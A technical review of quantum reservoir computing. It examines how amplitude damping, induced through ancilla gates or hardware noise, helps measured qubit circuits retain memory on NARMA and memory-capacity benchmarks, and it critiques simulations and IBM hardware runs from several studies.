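Without noise, the circuit followed the target for about 50 steps and then stopped responding, because repeated measurement had driven it to the maximally mixed state. The test period began at step 141, so the circuit was unresponsive for the whole test and most of the training. It would have looked much better on a sequence of 40 inputs. The comparison therefore shows that damping keeps the circuit working over a long run, but provides little evidence about whether damping improves it early on.

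The apparent harm from phase damping is odd. In the formulas of Monzani and colleagues, the noise acts after all the encoding gates and just before the measurement. As in the one-qubit example, phase damping at that point has no effect if the circuit measures every qubit, so its strength should have made no difference. The simulator may have applied the noise between individual gates, which the description also allows, or the apparent harm may have been random variation between runs.

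### Why forgetting is not enough

A reservoir has to forget old inputs. To test whether noise helps by making it forget, Monzani and colleagues correlated each qubit's measurement results with its results k steps earlier, over about 100,000 shots. The correlation faded as k grew, and faded faster with stronger noise. It faded similarly for the different kinds of noise, but only one of them improved the scores, so forgetting alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

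The similarity arises because the rotations and measurements make the correlation fade regardless of the noise. Over ten steps at γ = 0.03, amplitude damping further reduces the influence of an earlier result to 74%, and depolarizing noise to 66%.

Both kinds of noise make the effect of past inputs fade, but only amplitude damping keeps the circuit responding to new ones. In the one-qubit equation with γ = 0.03, the height under amplitude damping settles near 0.24 if cos x is 0.9 and near 0.13 if cos x is 0.8. Under depolarizing noise, it tends to zero in both cases.

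A later simulation of a different kind of hardware separates the two properties more clearly. In *Analog neutral-atom for in-memory processing in quantum reservoir computing*, Nigro, Giorgi and colleagues (2026) simulated rows of atoms that serve as qubits and receive each input through a change in a laser's frequency. Prati co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent confirmation. The simulation calculates the averages from the density matrix and includes no projective measurements, so the damping has no measurement effects to compensate for.

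With four atoms, all three kinds of noise made ten random starting states converge when the inputs were the same. The team then gave two copies of the reservoir different inputs, followed by identical ones. Depolarizing noise erased the difference between the copies before the identical inputs began. The difference disappeared fairly soon under phase damping and lasted longest under amplitude damping. Memory capacity, tested with eight atoms, was almost zero under depolarizing noise, higher under phase damping and highest under amplitude damping.

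Phase damping did preserve some memory in this system. Nigro and colleagues explain that the laser keeps rotating the atoms while the noise acts, and that the atoms drift only slowly to the maximally mixed state. The theorem still holds because the memory is temporary. On the NARMA tasks, amplitude damping gave errors from about 0.07 for p = 2 to 0.4 for p = 10. Always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1. Without noise, the error was above 10.

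Depolarizing noise can also help in some reservoirs. *Feedback-enhanced quantum reservoir computing with weak measurements* (2025) found that it slightly improved recall over a range of strengths in a weakly measured reservoir without feedback, possibly by changing how quickly the reservoir's memory faded. When the same kind of reservoir received its own measurement results as feedback, depolarizing noise only worsened performance.

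### From ideal noise to a model of an IBM processor

In a simulation, researchers can switch off every kind of noise except one, which is not possible on any present-day quantum computer. If two simulated runs differ only in the type of noise, any difference in their scores beyond statistical scatter is due to the noise. This makes the evidence that amplitude damping helps the Milan circuit fairly convincing.

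A real processor might not perform as well, because its qubits lose energy and coherence at the same time and are subject to other errors. The ideal simulations also apply noise of constant strength to each qubit separately, while in a real device the strength can drift and neighbouring qubits can disturb each other. The three kinds of noise do not include readout errors, in which the hardware reports the wrong measurement result. Monzani and colleagues advise users of real machines to correct readout errors and dephasing first and to leave energy loss uncorrected.

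As an intermediate step, the team repeated the simulation with a noise model that IBM supplies for its Osaka processor. The model combines depolarizing noise with thermal relaxation, which covers both energy loss and loss of coherence. To check that the combination was non-unital, they made the noise ten times stronger and plotted its effect on the Bloch sphere. The sphere's centre moved, which confirmed that it was. The circuit performed much better with this noise than without any, but slightly worse than with the best amplitude damping alone.

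This supports the idea that useful damping can outweigh the harmful noise that comes with it. But the model is an approximation built from separate channels, and the team did its hardware runs on a different IBM processor.

The simulations also compared measuring all seven qubits with measuring only some of them. The best amplitude damping strength was the same in both cases, and the best scores hardly depended on the number of measured qubits. When the circuit measured every qubit, performance remained acceptable as damping rose past the optimum, up to about γ = 0.1, but with partial measurement it deteriorated as soon as damping exceeded the optimum.

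For this reason the team measured all the qubits on the real machine, where it couldn't set the damping precisely. With better control of the noise, it could measure fewer qubits, which would save time and memory. Each unmeasured qubit gives the readout one fewer signal, so the result also suggests that the extra signals contributed little to these tasks.

### Earlier evidence that damping helps

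The Milan simulations followed several other studies of useful noise. *Quantum Noise-Induced Reservoir Computing* (2022) proposed that noise could let a quantum circuit process sequences. *Taking advantage of noise in quantum reservoir computing* (Domingo, Carlo and Borondo, 2023) compared the same three kinds of noise as the Milan team, but on a task without memory.

The reservoir had to predict the energy of the first excited state of lithium hydride, a two-atom molecule, from the molecule's ground state. Eight simulated qubits held the ground state for a given distance between the atoms. A random circuit then transformed that state, and a linear readout predicted the energy from averages for each qubit. Each molecular state was a separate problem, so the reservoir needed no memory of earlier inputs.

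Phase damping and depolarizing noise always made the predictions worse. Amplitude damping improved them, but only in short circuits with low error rates. With an error probability of 0.05% per gate, the noisy circuits did better than the noiseless ones up to about 135 gates. At 0.3%, the limit was about 65 gates. In long circuits, all three kinds of noise were harmful at all but the lowest error rate.

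Domingo and colleagues explain the difference through the readout signals. The two unital kinds of noise multiply each signal by a factor between 0 and 1, so a signal that is zero stays zero. Amplitude damping with probability p can turn a signal s that involves the height of one qubit into

s′ = (1 − p)s + p r

where r is the corresponding average with that qubit left out. A signal of zero can therefore become nonzero and give the readout something new to use. For a single qubit r is 1, and the formula becomes the damping step in the one-qubit equation.

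Monzani and colleagues say that their results confirm this study, but the two agree only partly. In the lithium hydride task, damping modestly improved a circuit that already worked without it. In the Milan circuit, damping offsets the effect of repeated measurement, which the lithium hydride task did not involve.

*Dissipation as a resource for Quantum Reservoir Computing* (Sannia, Martínez-Peña and colleagues, 2022; published in *Quantum* in 2024) compares two ways of removing old information from a simulated network of five qubits, rather than different kinds of noise. In the older design, the network erases one qubit at each step and writes the new input into it. In the design the paper proposes, every qubit loses energy continuously at an adjustable rate γ, and a magnetic field supplies the input.

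The network with continuous loss reproduced past inputs more accurately at every delay tested, up to 20 steps, and also did better on NARMA. When both networks continued a chaotic sequence for 150 steps, its mean squared error was 0.008, against 0.05 for the older design. The best amount of loss depended on how old the input to be reproduced was. The best value of the loss rate multiplied by the time spent on each input was 10 for the most recent inputs, which is almost complete decay, 1 for delays of two to five steps, and 0.1 for longer delays. These results strongly support making damping adjustable, as the Milan team later did.

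Part of the advantage may come from having an extra setting to tune, the loss rate, which the older design lacked. The advantage also depends on precise averages. Sannia and colleagues varied the number of measurement samples from 10,000 to a trillion, and the older design recalled inputs better when samples were relatively scarce. Their conclusion that the improvement is robust to limited sampling therefore holds only when there are enough samples.

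### A geometric explanation

In *On the question of noise as a resource in quantum computing* (May 2026), Montes, Borondo and Carlo proposed a geometric reason why amplitude damping might help. Two of them had worked on the lithium hydride study. They start with a qubit in a definite state, which is a point on the surface of the Bloch sphere. Damping moves the point inside the sphere, and they then move it straight outwards, back to the surface. Together, the two steps shift points towards state 0 and change the spacing between them.

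Near state 1, at the south pole, the area of a small patch of the surface changes by a factor of (1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ)². Near state 0, at the north pole, the factor is 1 − γ. For γ = 0.03, patches at the south pole grow by about 10% and patches at the north pole shrink by 3%. Some part of the surface expands as long as γ is below 3/4. Montes and colleagues argue that this expansion spreads states out and so makes a circuit's output more varied.

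The researchers tested the idea on random circuits of six and seven qubits, measuring how closely the output statistics matched those of states drawn uniformly at random. With six qubits and damping of γ = 0.001, about 150 noisy gates gave as close a match as 200 noiseless ones. With seven qubits, 180 noisy gates did as well as 220 noiseless ones. The effect was stronger when every qubit started in state 1, where the expansion is greatest, but too much damping prevented a close match.

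Montes and colleagues call the map globally expanding, which overstates the effect. For γ below ½, the map sends the surface of the sphere onto itself exactly once, so the growth near state 1 and the shrinkage near state 0 cancel out overall. Only states that start in the right region spread out. The outward push is a mathematical device, since a real damped qubit stays inside the sphere. They acknowledge that the approximation soon fails as noise accumulates.

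They did not test a reservoir on any learning task. Their mechanism may help explain the lithium hydride results, which came from short random circuits built from the same gates. It explains less about the Milan circuit, where the main problem is the mixing that the outward push removes.

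## How the team produces damping on purpose, and how it performs in simulation

Damping helped the simulated circuit only within a range of strengths, and on a real processor the user has little say over the strength. A qubit in state 1 decays with a characteristic time T₁, its lifetime, so a time step of duration t produces damping of

γ = 1 − e^(−t/T₁)

The user can change only t, so Monzani and colleagues tuned the noise in their hardware runs by slowing the circuit down. A longer wait also slows the whole computation and gives harmful noise more time to build up.

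Waiting also damps each qubit by a different amount. The seven qubits of an IBM processor used in *Overcoming the Coherence Time Barrier in Quantum Machine Learning on Temporal Data* (Hu, Khan and colleagues, 2023) had lifetimes ranging from 63 to 164 microseconds. A time step of 20 microseconds would give damping of 27% in the shortest-lived qubit and 11% in the longest-lived.

The lifetimes also drift. Microscopic defects in the material can take energy from a qubit, and the defects' frequencies change over time. According to *Error mitigation with stabilized noise in superconducting quantum processors* (2024), the resulting fluctuations can occur over unpredictable time scales. *Real-Time Correlation of Relaxation, Dephasing, and Two-level System Dynamics in Transmon Qubits* (2026) confirmed the cause by tracking individual defects and qubits at the same time. Hu and colleagues did some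 of their runs several hours apart, and lifetimes were much shorter in some of their experiments than in others.

Error mitigation, which reduces the effects of noise without fully correcting errors, offers no finer control. The Milan circuit needs a method that leaves the damping alone, but several common methods start with Pauli twirling, in which software adds random simple gates before and after each operation. These gates cancel out in a noiseless circuit, but in a noisy one they turn the noise, including any damping, into random bit flips and phase flips on average. *Digital quantum simulation of many-body systems* (2025) names two mitigation methods that need the noise in this form.

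*General Noise Channels and Mid-Circuit Measurements for Pre-Trajectory Sampling with Batched Execution* (2026) works out what twirling does to amplitude damping. The twirled noise flips a qubit with probability γ/2 even if the qubit is in state 0, which ordinary damping leaves unchanged. Damping changes the qubit's height z in the Bloch sphere to (1 − γ)z + γ. Twirling keeps the shrinkage to (1 − γ)z but removes the added γ, which is the push towards state 0 and the one part that the Milan circuit needs. Full error correction would remove the damping entirely, so a reservoir on a fault-tolerant machine has to get its non-unital step from the program.

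### Three designs for a gate-based reservoir

In an appendix, Ricci and colleagues set their circuit beside two older designs, which get their non-unital step from resets.

One of these designs is the one that Molteni, Destri and Prati used in 2023, in which the input x_t sets the odds between two fixed circuits and random resets remove old information. If a reset occurs with probability ε at each step and puts the register in a fixed state σ, the average over runs is

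ρ_t = (1 − ε)[x_t E₀(ρ_{t−1}) + (1 − x_t) E₁(ρ_{t−1})] + εσ

where E₀ and E₁ are the two circuits. An input from k steps ago can influence only the runs that have had no reset since, which are a fraction (1 − ε)^k of the total. With ε = 0.1, that is 35% after ten steps. The design therefore has a single setting for memory, which the 2023 study optimised. However, each reset discards recent inputs along with old ones. The signals are also limited, since each input enters the formula only linearly. They can contain products of inputs from different steps but never the square of a single input.

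The other design has a hidden group of qubits. In the version by Hu and colleagues, the hardware measures the readout qubits at each step and resets them to 0, while the hidden memory qubits are left unmeasured and retain information from earlier steps. Franceschetto, Mujal and Martínez-Peña (2026) show in *Measurement-enabled online quantum processing with amplitude encoding* that, averaged over measurement outcomes, measuring and resetting the readout qubits is equivalent to discarding them and supplying fresh ones.

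To test the resets, Hu and colleagues used channel equalisation, in which the network must recover a transmitted message from a distorted, noisy signal. They simulated two memory qubits and four readout qubits, and trained the readout on messages of 100 symbols. The error rate stayed about the same for messages of up to 5,000 symbols, even when the qubits' lifetime was only ten time steps. Without resets, the error rate rose to the level of random guessing. Roughly the same happened when the team removed the resets on the IBM processor.

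The memory of such a reservoir depends on the whole circuit. Hu and colleagues could change the memory's length by orders of magnitude when they let the qubits interact for longer. But Connerty and Evans (2026) argue in *Controllable Quantum Memory Capacity in Quantum Reservoir Networks with Tunable partial-SWAPs* that existing gate-based versions have no single parameter that controls memory, so the random choice of gate angles largely determines how much the network retains.

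The Milan circuit measures every qubit at each step and never resets the reservoir qubits, so the user has one number to adjust, the damping angle. Each measurement collapses the entire register, which Connerty and Evans count as a disadvantage because entanglement can't survive from one step to the next.

In simulations of five qubits, Morguí-Sancho and colleagues found that projective measurement of the whole register worked better than measuring and resetting four qubits, which gave the worst results at every memory length. But resetting four qubits out of five is an extreme version of the design with hidden memory, and the simulated reservoir already had another source of dissipation.

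### The damping circuit, gate by gate

The damping step comes immediately after the mid-circuit measurement, when each reservoir qubit is in a definite 0 or 1. Ricci and colleagues pair each one with an ancilla in state 0 and apply two gates. A CNOT with the reservoir qubit as control copies the outcome to the ancilla. A controlled rotation then turns the reservoir qubit about the X axis by a fixed angle ϑ only if the ancilla is in state 1. Finally, the hardware resets the ancilla to 0. The table shows the states for both outcomes, with the reservoir qubit written first and the ancilla second.

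| Stage | Outcome was 0 | Outcome was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| After the CNOT | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| After the controlled rotation | 0, 0 | combination of 1, 1 and 0, 1 |
| Chance that the reservoir qubit is now in state 1 | 0 | cos²(ϑ/2) |

The caption of the preprint's circuit diagram gives the gates in this order. The text uses the same symbol for the control and the target of the rotation, but the ancilla must be the control, because in the formula that follows, the reservoir qubit changes while the ancilla stays in state 1.

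The strength of the damping follows from the last column. The rotation turns |1⟩ into cos(ϑ/2)|1⟩ − i sin(ϑ/2)|0⟩. If P₀ and P₁ are the fractions of runs that gave 0 and 1, the new fractions are

P₁′ = P₁ cos²(ϑ/2)

P₀′ = P₀ + P₁ sin²(ϑ/2)

Amplitude damping multiplies P₁ by 1 − γ, so γ = sin²(ϑ/2). An angle of 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, gives γ = 0.15. An angle of 0.6 radians gives 0.09, and a half turn empties state 1.

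The preprint contains two slips here. The last line of its appendix calculation has a cosine where the sine belongs, which would mean complete damping at ϑ = 0. Equation 6 in the main text is not normalised, so its probabilities don't add up to 1. It is best read as shorthand for the appendix calculation.

The appendix also leaves out the coherences, which has more serious consequences. After an outcome of 1, the ancilla stays in state 1 whether or not the reservoir qubit drops to 0. It therefore keeps no record of the drop, and the reservoir qubit ends up in a true combination of 0 and 1. The next input x rotates the qubit about the same axis, so the two angles add up. In a circuit of one qubit, the chances of a flip at the next measurement are

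from 0 to 1: sin²(x/2)

from 1 to 0: sin²((x + ϑ)/2)

The one-qubit equation assumes exact amplitude damping, which would respond identically to x and −x, but the gates in the preprint respond differently to each. With ϑ = 0.8, the qubit settles at 1.3% ones for a constant input of 0.1 and at 2.1% for −0.1, whereas exact damping would give 1.6% for both. This difference may be useful, since the NARMA input takes both signs, but it also means that some inputs cancel the damping. At x = −0.4, the two flips are equally likely, and the qubit drifts to the maximally mixed state.

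A second CNOT, with the memory qubit as control, would remove the effect. Connerty and Evans use a CNOT and a controlled rotation in the same way, then add this gate. With it, the ancilla ends in state 1 only if the memory qubit has dropped to 0. They prove that the result is amplitude damping, apart from a change of phase.

### Why the ancilla needs a reset, and what it costs

Gates alone are unital, so the non-unital step has to come from resetting the ancilla to state 0. With ϑ = 0.8, a maximally mixed reservoir qubit ends up with a 58% chance of being measured as 0. The ancilla takes up some of the qubit's randomness, and the reset then removes it.

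Resetting the ancillas is not enough. Hu and colleagues examined an earlier proposal that connects the reservoir to ancillas only through CNOT gates, then measures and resets the ancillas. On long messages, its error rate was close to that of random guessing, because a CNOT copies the qubit's value without moving the qubit towards 0. The Milan circuit would have the same problem at ϑ = 0.

Damping adds many gates to the circuit. Seven qubits and 200 time steps require 1,400 damping operations, each with two two-qubit gates, for a total of 2,800 gates. The CNOT chain that links the qubits uses about 1,200. On the simulator, the team reused a single ancilla to keep the matrices small. For real hardware, it recommends spreading the work over all the available qubits, because fewer resets save time and reduce errors.

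Ancillas also need to be next to the qubits they serve, or the circuit needs extra gates to move states around. Because of this limit, Franceschetto and colleagues could attach ancillas to only three of their five memory qubits when they ran a different ancilla circuit on a 156-qubit IBM processor. Connerty and Evans also object that the number of successive gate layers in the Milan design grows in proportion to the number of qubits. The CNOT chain is enough to cause this growth because its gates act one after another, and a shared ancilla would add to the delay.

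In principle, the circuit could work without ancillas. The measurement has already established which qubits are in state 1, so a machine that can choose gates based on results during a run could rotate those qubits by ϑ directly, with the same effect on the reservoir.

### Performance at different damping angles

Ricci and colleagues varied the angle ϑ on a local simulator and repeated each benchmark 12 times with seven qubits. Memory capacity was highest and the NARMA error lowest near ϑ = 0.8. Both benchmarks gave their best results in the same range of angles, so the team regards memory capacity as a reliable guide to performance on other tasks. The best angle still changed with the task and the circuit.

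At ϑ = 0.8 the damping is 0.15, about five times the best strength in the intrinsic-noise study. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the circuits encode the input differently and the gates don't produce exact amplitude damping.

Connerty and Evans also found that intermediate strengths worked best in most of their simulations, but their optimum was much higher. With 16 qubits, the best settings for recalling past inputs correspond to damping of 58% or 73% per step, depending on how many times the circuit repeated the encoding. Their optimum is probably higher because they read out only the ancillas, which receive little information when the damping is weak. They tried only one random circuit per setting, so the exact values are uncertain.

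On NARMA, the Milan circuit reproduced the target almost perfectly up to p = 9. From there to p = 18, the longest version tested, the output became noisier but still followed the peaks and valleys. This fits the strength of the damping, since at γ = 0.15 damping alone leaves 23% of a difference in height after nine steps and 5% after eighteen.

These tasks require less memory than the values of p suggest, because the input changes slowly. Its fastest component repeats about every 20 steps, so recent values are a good guide to older ones. *Quantumness can enhance resilience to statistical noise in spin-network quantum reservoir computing* (2025) likewise found much higher memory capacities when the input varied slowly. Success on NARMA-9 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit could recall nine unrelated numbers.

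The team's other test was to predict the next value of a Mackey–Glass series, a common source of chaotic data. The series follows the equation

dx/dt = 0.2 x(t − τ) / (1 + x(t − τ)ⁿ) − 0.1 x(t)

in which the rate of change depends on the present value and on the value a time τ earlier. With τ = 17, the motion is chaotic. The reservoir received 2,000 values, of which 1,300 served for training and 500 for testing.

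The test looks very easy at the sampling interval given in the preprint, 0.01, though Ricci and colleagues present the result as further evidence that the algorithm is effective. If that interval is in the equation's own units of time, the whole series covers 20 units, little more than one delay, which is too short for chaos to matter, and successive values would be almost identical. If the series also rose or fell steadily during the test, repeating the current value would give a normalised error of about 0.00005.

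A longer interval would make the task harder, but errors still couldn't build up, because the reservoir receives the true current value before each prediction. Sannia and colleagues tested their network on a more demanding task, continuing a chaotic series for 150 steps.

### Joint observables and the role of entanglement

The controllable-damping study also takes more information from each measurement than the intrinsic-noise study did. Ricci and colleagues add averages of the products of two or three qubits' outcomes to the Z averages of individual qubits. Seven qubits form 21 pairs and 35 triples, so the readout can use 7 signals from single qubits, 28 with pairs added, or 63 with triples as well.

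The extra signals are products calculated from the complete string of outcomes that each shot already gives, so they require no further measurements and add no disturbance. Measuring the reservoir several times per input also gives more signals, but Morguí-Sancho and colleagues found that this helps only up to a point, after which the added disturbance outweighs the added information.

Ricci and colleagues tested the larger readouts on simulated circuits of three, five and seven qubits, using 12 input sequences of 200 steps. The joint observables improved memory capacity, and the team attributes the gain to quantum correlations between the qubits.

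Its supporting example is an entangled pair of qubits whose outcomes always agree. Only the average of the product of the two outcomes distinguishes this pair from two independent coin tosses. The example shows why it is useful to measure correlations, but those correlations need not be quantum. A pair prepared as 00 in half of the runs and as 11 in the other half is not entangled, yet all its Z averages match those of the entangled pair. Distinguishing these two states requires measurements along another axis, and the Milan readout uses only Z.

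Some of the gain may come from having more signals, since a linear readout can fit more functions with 63 signals than with seven. This would be true even if the qubits were independent. If two independent qubits have averages z₁ and z₂, the average of their product is z₁z₂, a nonlinear function that a linear readout can't form from z₁ and z₂. But an ordinary computer could multiply the two averages after the measurement, so this part of the gain doesn't require entanglement.

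Hu and colleagues compared a highly connected circuit of six simulated qubits with one split into two groups of three, using 16 signals from each to control for the number of signals. The split circuit made significantly more errors. In the connected circuit, 15 independent combinations of signals responded to the input, compared with six in the split one. Links between qubits therefore make the signals more varied, but they can create ordinary correlations as well as entanglement, and this comparison does not separate their effects.

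Studies of other reservoirs have looked at entanglement more directly. *Quantumness can enhance resilience to statistical noise in spin-network quantum reservoir computing* defines an entanglement advantage as an entangled reservoir performing better than the same reservoir with low entanglement. The advantage appeared with quickly varying inputs and persisted under measurement noise, but the entangled reservoir did worse on slowly varying inputs. *The Role of Entanglement in Quantum Reservoir Computing* (2025) simulated coupled oscillators and found that moderate entanglement improved predictions unless the input frequency was too high.

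*Dual-unitary Circuits as a Platform for Quantum Reservoir Computing* (2026) also found that moderate entanglement worked best. It examined the choice of readout signals separately and found that this mattered little in circuits with chaotic dynamics but a great deal in circuits with more regular dynamics. A similar test of the Milan reservoir would vary the entanglement while keeping the same readout signals.

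In the version with CNOT gates, rotating the target of a CNOT about the X axis has the same effect before the gate as after it. The block is therefore equivalent to rotating every qubit first and then applying all the CNOT gates. Applied to a string of bits, these gates only replace it with another string, such as 110 with 100, and the qubits are measured immediately afterward.

A short classical program could do the same. It would store the last string, flip each 0 with probability sin²(x/2) and each 1 with probability sin²((x + ϑ)/2), apply the CNOT rule and record the new string. Its strings would have exactly the same statistics as those from a quantum circuit without hardware noise, including the averages of all the products. The qubits become entangled before each measurement, but the output doesn't depend on the entanglement. This version's better memory therefore comes from correlations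 that ordinary random bits can reproduce. The argument may not extend to the version with Toffoli gates, which can rotate a qubit after using it as a control.

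## Experiments on IBM quantum processors

Several groups tried reservoir computing on IBM machines before the Milan team did. In *Temporal information processing on noisy quantum computers*, Chen, Nurdin and Yamamoto (2020) ran small proof-of-principle reservoirs that used programmed random resets to erase old inputs. *Natural quantum reservoir computing for temporal information processing* (2021) relied on the hardware's natural noise instead, and tested this approach on a standard benchmark and on recognising objects from sensor data.

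Tomoyuki Kubota, Yudai Suzuki and colleagues then asked how much of the processing comes from the noise. Their 2022 preprint, *Quantum Noise-Induced Reservoir Computing*, which led to a journal article in 2023, uses a circuit that would produce no useful output on a perfect machine. Each qubit starts on the equator of the Bloch sphere, and on such a machine the gates would keep its Z average at zero for every input. If the Z averages vary with the input, hardware imperfections must be the cause.

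The team used 12 qubits on each of four IBM processors, and tested two different sets of qubits on one of them. The input was a sequence of 200 random values. The team took 8,192 shots for every time step and ran ten repetitions. The circuit had no mid-circuit measurements, so it restarted from the beginning for each step. The score was the sum of how well the signals reproduced various functions of recent inputs, and its maximum with 12 signals is 12.

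The signals responded to the data, mainly to the current input and the two before it. Kubota and colleagues also report that the processors with the highest error rates scored best, but their table contradicts this. The two sets of qubits on the Manhattan processor had the highest CNOT error rates, about 1.6% and 2.6%. For inputs of both signs, they scored 0.20 and 0.36, while the Montreal processor, whose CNOT error rate was below 1%, scored 1.04. A CNOT error rate also combines damping with harmful errors, so even a clear trend would not have shown which kind of noise helped.

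### Repeated measurements on one machine

Restarting the circuit for every time step is slow. Yasuda, Suzuki and colleagues (2023) avoided these restarts in *Quantum reservoir computing with repeated measurements on superconducting devices* by giving each reservoir qubit an ancilla. A CNOT copies the qubit's value to the ancilla, and the hardware measures and resets the ancilla while the reservoir keeps running. For a later revision of the paper, the team redid all its experiments on 156-qubit IBM machines, and the figures here come from that version.

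On the Kingston processor, the team compared this method with the older one, which restarts the circuit and relies on natural noise. Both used 12 reservoir qubits, 100 time steps and 8,192 shots, and were tested on the same tasks with the same error formula. The new method produced one output sequence in 8.1 seconds, while the older one took 226 seconds. The new method's test error was 0.0011 on NARMA-5, compared with 0.0038 for the older one, and 0.0020 on NARMA-10, compared with 0.0064. On NARMA-2, its error was roughly half that of the older method.

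This is the CNOT-only design that Hu and colleagues found performed close to random guessing on long messages, and Yasuda and colleagues accept that an ideal version would lose information about its inputs. They suggest that decoherence in the real device makes the evolution non-unital, which prevents or delays the loss. Consistent with this explanation, the reservoir used the air pressure inside a soft robot arm to estimate how far the arm bent in a longer experiment, and it still followed the main features of the motion after 1,000 steps. But the team did not identify which type of noise was responsible.

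A larger reservoir, with 90 reservoir qubits and 30 ancillas, performed worse. Its NARMA-2 test errors on four processors ranged from 0.000039 to 0.000055. These errors are small only because the target hardly varies. Always guessing the target's average over the test period would give an error of about 0.000025, calculated from the published formulas. The smaller reservoir's error was 0.000007, clearly below that baseline, but the 120-qubit version's error was above it on all four processors. Yasuda and colleagues found no reproducible response to the inputs in the large reservoir and consider noise the probable cause.

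### The intrinsic-noise run on IBM Brisbane

Monzani and colleagues ran their intrinsic-noise circuit on IBM Brisbane, a 127-qubit machine with an Eagle processor. They used seven qubits and measured all of them at every step. They shortened the input from 200 values to 80 because of cost and the cloud service's limits on circuit size. Each experiment consisted of 90 jobs of five circuits, with 30 shots per circuit, for a total of 13,500 shots. The team repeated each experiment five times.

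The team split each rotation by an angle α into d successive rotations by α/d to slow the circuit and so increase the damping. They used an emulator to help choose d = 4, a compromise between stronger noise and the limit on the number of operations. The extra gates also added their own errors, which a simple delay would have avoided.

The preprint plots the average output with error bars of one standard deviation but gives no error values for these results. According to Monzani and colleagues, the outputs followed the targets considerably better than a noiseless simulation did. The match worsened from NARMA-2 to NARMA-5 and NARMA-8. They conclude that the machine's unital noise dominated on NARMA-8.

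The researchers concluded that the results were relatively poor overall because the machine's error rates were already too low. This can be true even if unital noise was to blame for the NARMA-8 result, because the machine had too little damping but enough of the other errors to degrade the signals.

The noiseless simulation is a weak baseline. It differs from the hardware run in every kind of noise, so comparing the two can't show that damping caused the improvement. The simulation also loses the target only after about 50 of the 80 steps, so noise could make the difference only in roughly the last 30.

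### Why better hardware needs induced damping

Better hardware reduces natural damping, but measurement erases the inputs just as quickly on a perfect machine. The table shows how the results of the one-qubit equation change as the qubit's lifetime grows, assuming each time step takes 3 microseconds. The last column is the difference between the settled Z averages for two constant inputs, cos x = 0.9 and cos x = 0.8.

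| Qubit lifetime | Natural damping per step | Difference between the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 microseconds | 3% | 0.10 |
| 300 microseconds | 1% | 0.04 |
| 1,000 microseconds | 0.3% | 0.014 |

With 13,500 shots, the typical sampling error of a Z average near zero is about 0.009. On the longest-lived qubit, the difference between the two inputs is therefore hardly larger than the statistical scatter.

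Induced damping avoids this problem because its strength depends on the angle ϑ, not on the qubit's lifetime. Better hardware improves it by making the extra gates and resets more accurate. Morguí-Sancho and colleagues note that fast and reliable resets have only recently become available on superconducting devices.

### The induced-damping run on IBM Torino

Ricci and colleagues tested their damping circuit on IBM Torino, a 133-qubit machine with a newer Heron processor. They again used 80 inputs and repeated each experiment five times. Because the service limits the number of entangling gates, they ran only the CNOT version of the circuit. With the seven qubits used in the simulations, 80 steps need 480 CNOTs for the chain and another 1,120 two-qubit gates for the damping.

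The preprint is inconsistent about some of the settings. It reports 10,800 repetitions of the circuit but describes them as 120 batches of 60 shots, which makes 7,200. It also lists the length of the test set as 50 steps, but this must be the length of the training set, since the corresponding figure for the simulations, 130, is given elsewhere as the training length. After a washout of 20 steps and training on 50, only ten steps remain for testing, about half a cycle of the input's fastest component.

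The team ran each test with and without induced damping, using different angles for the two benchmarks. As with Brisbane, they presented the results as plots of the mean and standard deviation, with no error values.

| Test | Damping angle ϑ | Result with induced damping, as the team describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 0.6 | drastically better than without it |
| NARMA-2 | 0.8 | good |
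| NARMA-5 | 0.8 | good |
| NARMA-8 | 0.8 | beginning to deteriorate |

Ricci and colleagues report that induced damping improved performance on NARMA, but they do not quantify the gain for each memory length. They also report that joint observables helped on the hardware, as in simulation.

The Milan team attributes the decline on harder tasks to dephasing and depolarizing noise. Depolarizing errors are the more likely cause. Dephasing has no effect just before a measurement, so it can cause errors only between the damping rotation and the next input, when a qubit may be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Depolarizing errors change the measured values, and the damping gates add many opportunities for them. On an emulator without the hardware's limitations, the circuit handled longer tasks, and the team expects better machines to do so too.

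### What the comparisons control for

The Torino experiment has the better control, because both runs used the same processor and task. The run without induced damping still had the machine's natural damping, so it shows roughly what the hardware can do by itself. The comparison supports the main practical claim that the added gates help when a machine's own noise is insufficient.

The cause of the improvement is less certain. The preprint doesn't specify whether the undamped run kept the ancilla gates with ϑ set to zero or left them out. If the team kept them, the two circuits took equally long and had nearly the same gate errors, so the angle was the only important difference. If the team left them out, the damped circuit took longer and so had more natural damping, but it also had many more gates, whose errors would have worked against the improvement. The preprint also doesn't report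 whether the team alternated the two kinds of run, which would have kept drift in qubit lifetimes from skewing the comparison.

Besides setting the damping, the angle affects whether the circuit responds to the sign of its input. An ideal undamped circuit responds identically to x and −x, whereas the damping gates make the response depend on the sign. The memory test requires recovering past inputs that can be positive or negative, so the undamped circuit would do badly even if measurement erased nothing. Part of the large gain in memory capacity may therefore come from sensitivity to sign. Yasuda and colleagues observed the same insensitivity to sign on their hardware when they varied the measurement strength using inputs spread evenly around zero. Their reservoir could reproduce only even-order functions, such as squares and products of two inputs. A test using only positive inputs, or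 a damping circuit with the second CNOT that Connerty and Evans use, would separate the effect of sign sensitivity from that of damping.

It is also unclear whether the run was long enough for measurement to erase the inputs. The NARMA input never exceeds 0.1, and the preprint mentions no scaling before the circuit uses it as an angle in radians. Such small rotations flip the qubits very rarely. In a noiseless, undamped circuit of seven qubits that all start in state 0, every Z average would still be above 0.6 after 80 steps, whereas it would be zero in the maximally mixed state. If the team did not scale the inputs, the undamped run must have failed for other reasons, such as hardware noise or the insensitivity to sign. A longer sequence or larger angles would test the theory more directly.

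Another concern is that the readout's regression has only 50 training steps. It has to fit 28 weights when it uses 28 signals from single qubits and pairs, and with 63 signals it has more weights than steps. The preprint doesn't report how many signals each hardware result used. Even a good fit needs careful interpretation. When Yasuda and colleagues set the coupling between the reservoir and its ancillas to zero, the trained readout still followed the target to some extent, especially during training. They suspect that unwanted interactions between neighbouring qubits caused this, though a linear fit to a slowly varying target could also contribute.

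### Comparing Brisbane with Torino

Ricci and colleagues claim an improvement over earlier experiments that relied on intrinsic noise, including the one on Brisbane. They consider the result stronger because the newer machine has less natural damping to help the circuit. But too many other things changed between the two studies to compare their results directly.

| | Brisbane | Torino |
|---|---|---|
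| Source of damping | hardware noise, in a slowed circuit | added gates, plus hardware noise |
| Input rotations | about two axes | about X only |
| Readout | averages of single qubits | joint observables as well |
| Shots | 13,500 | 10,800 or 7,200 |
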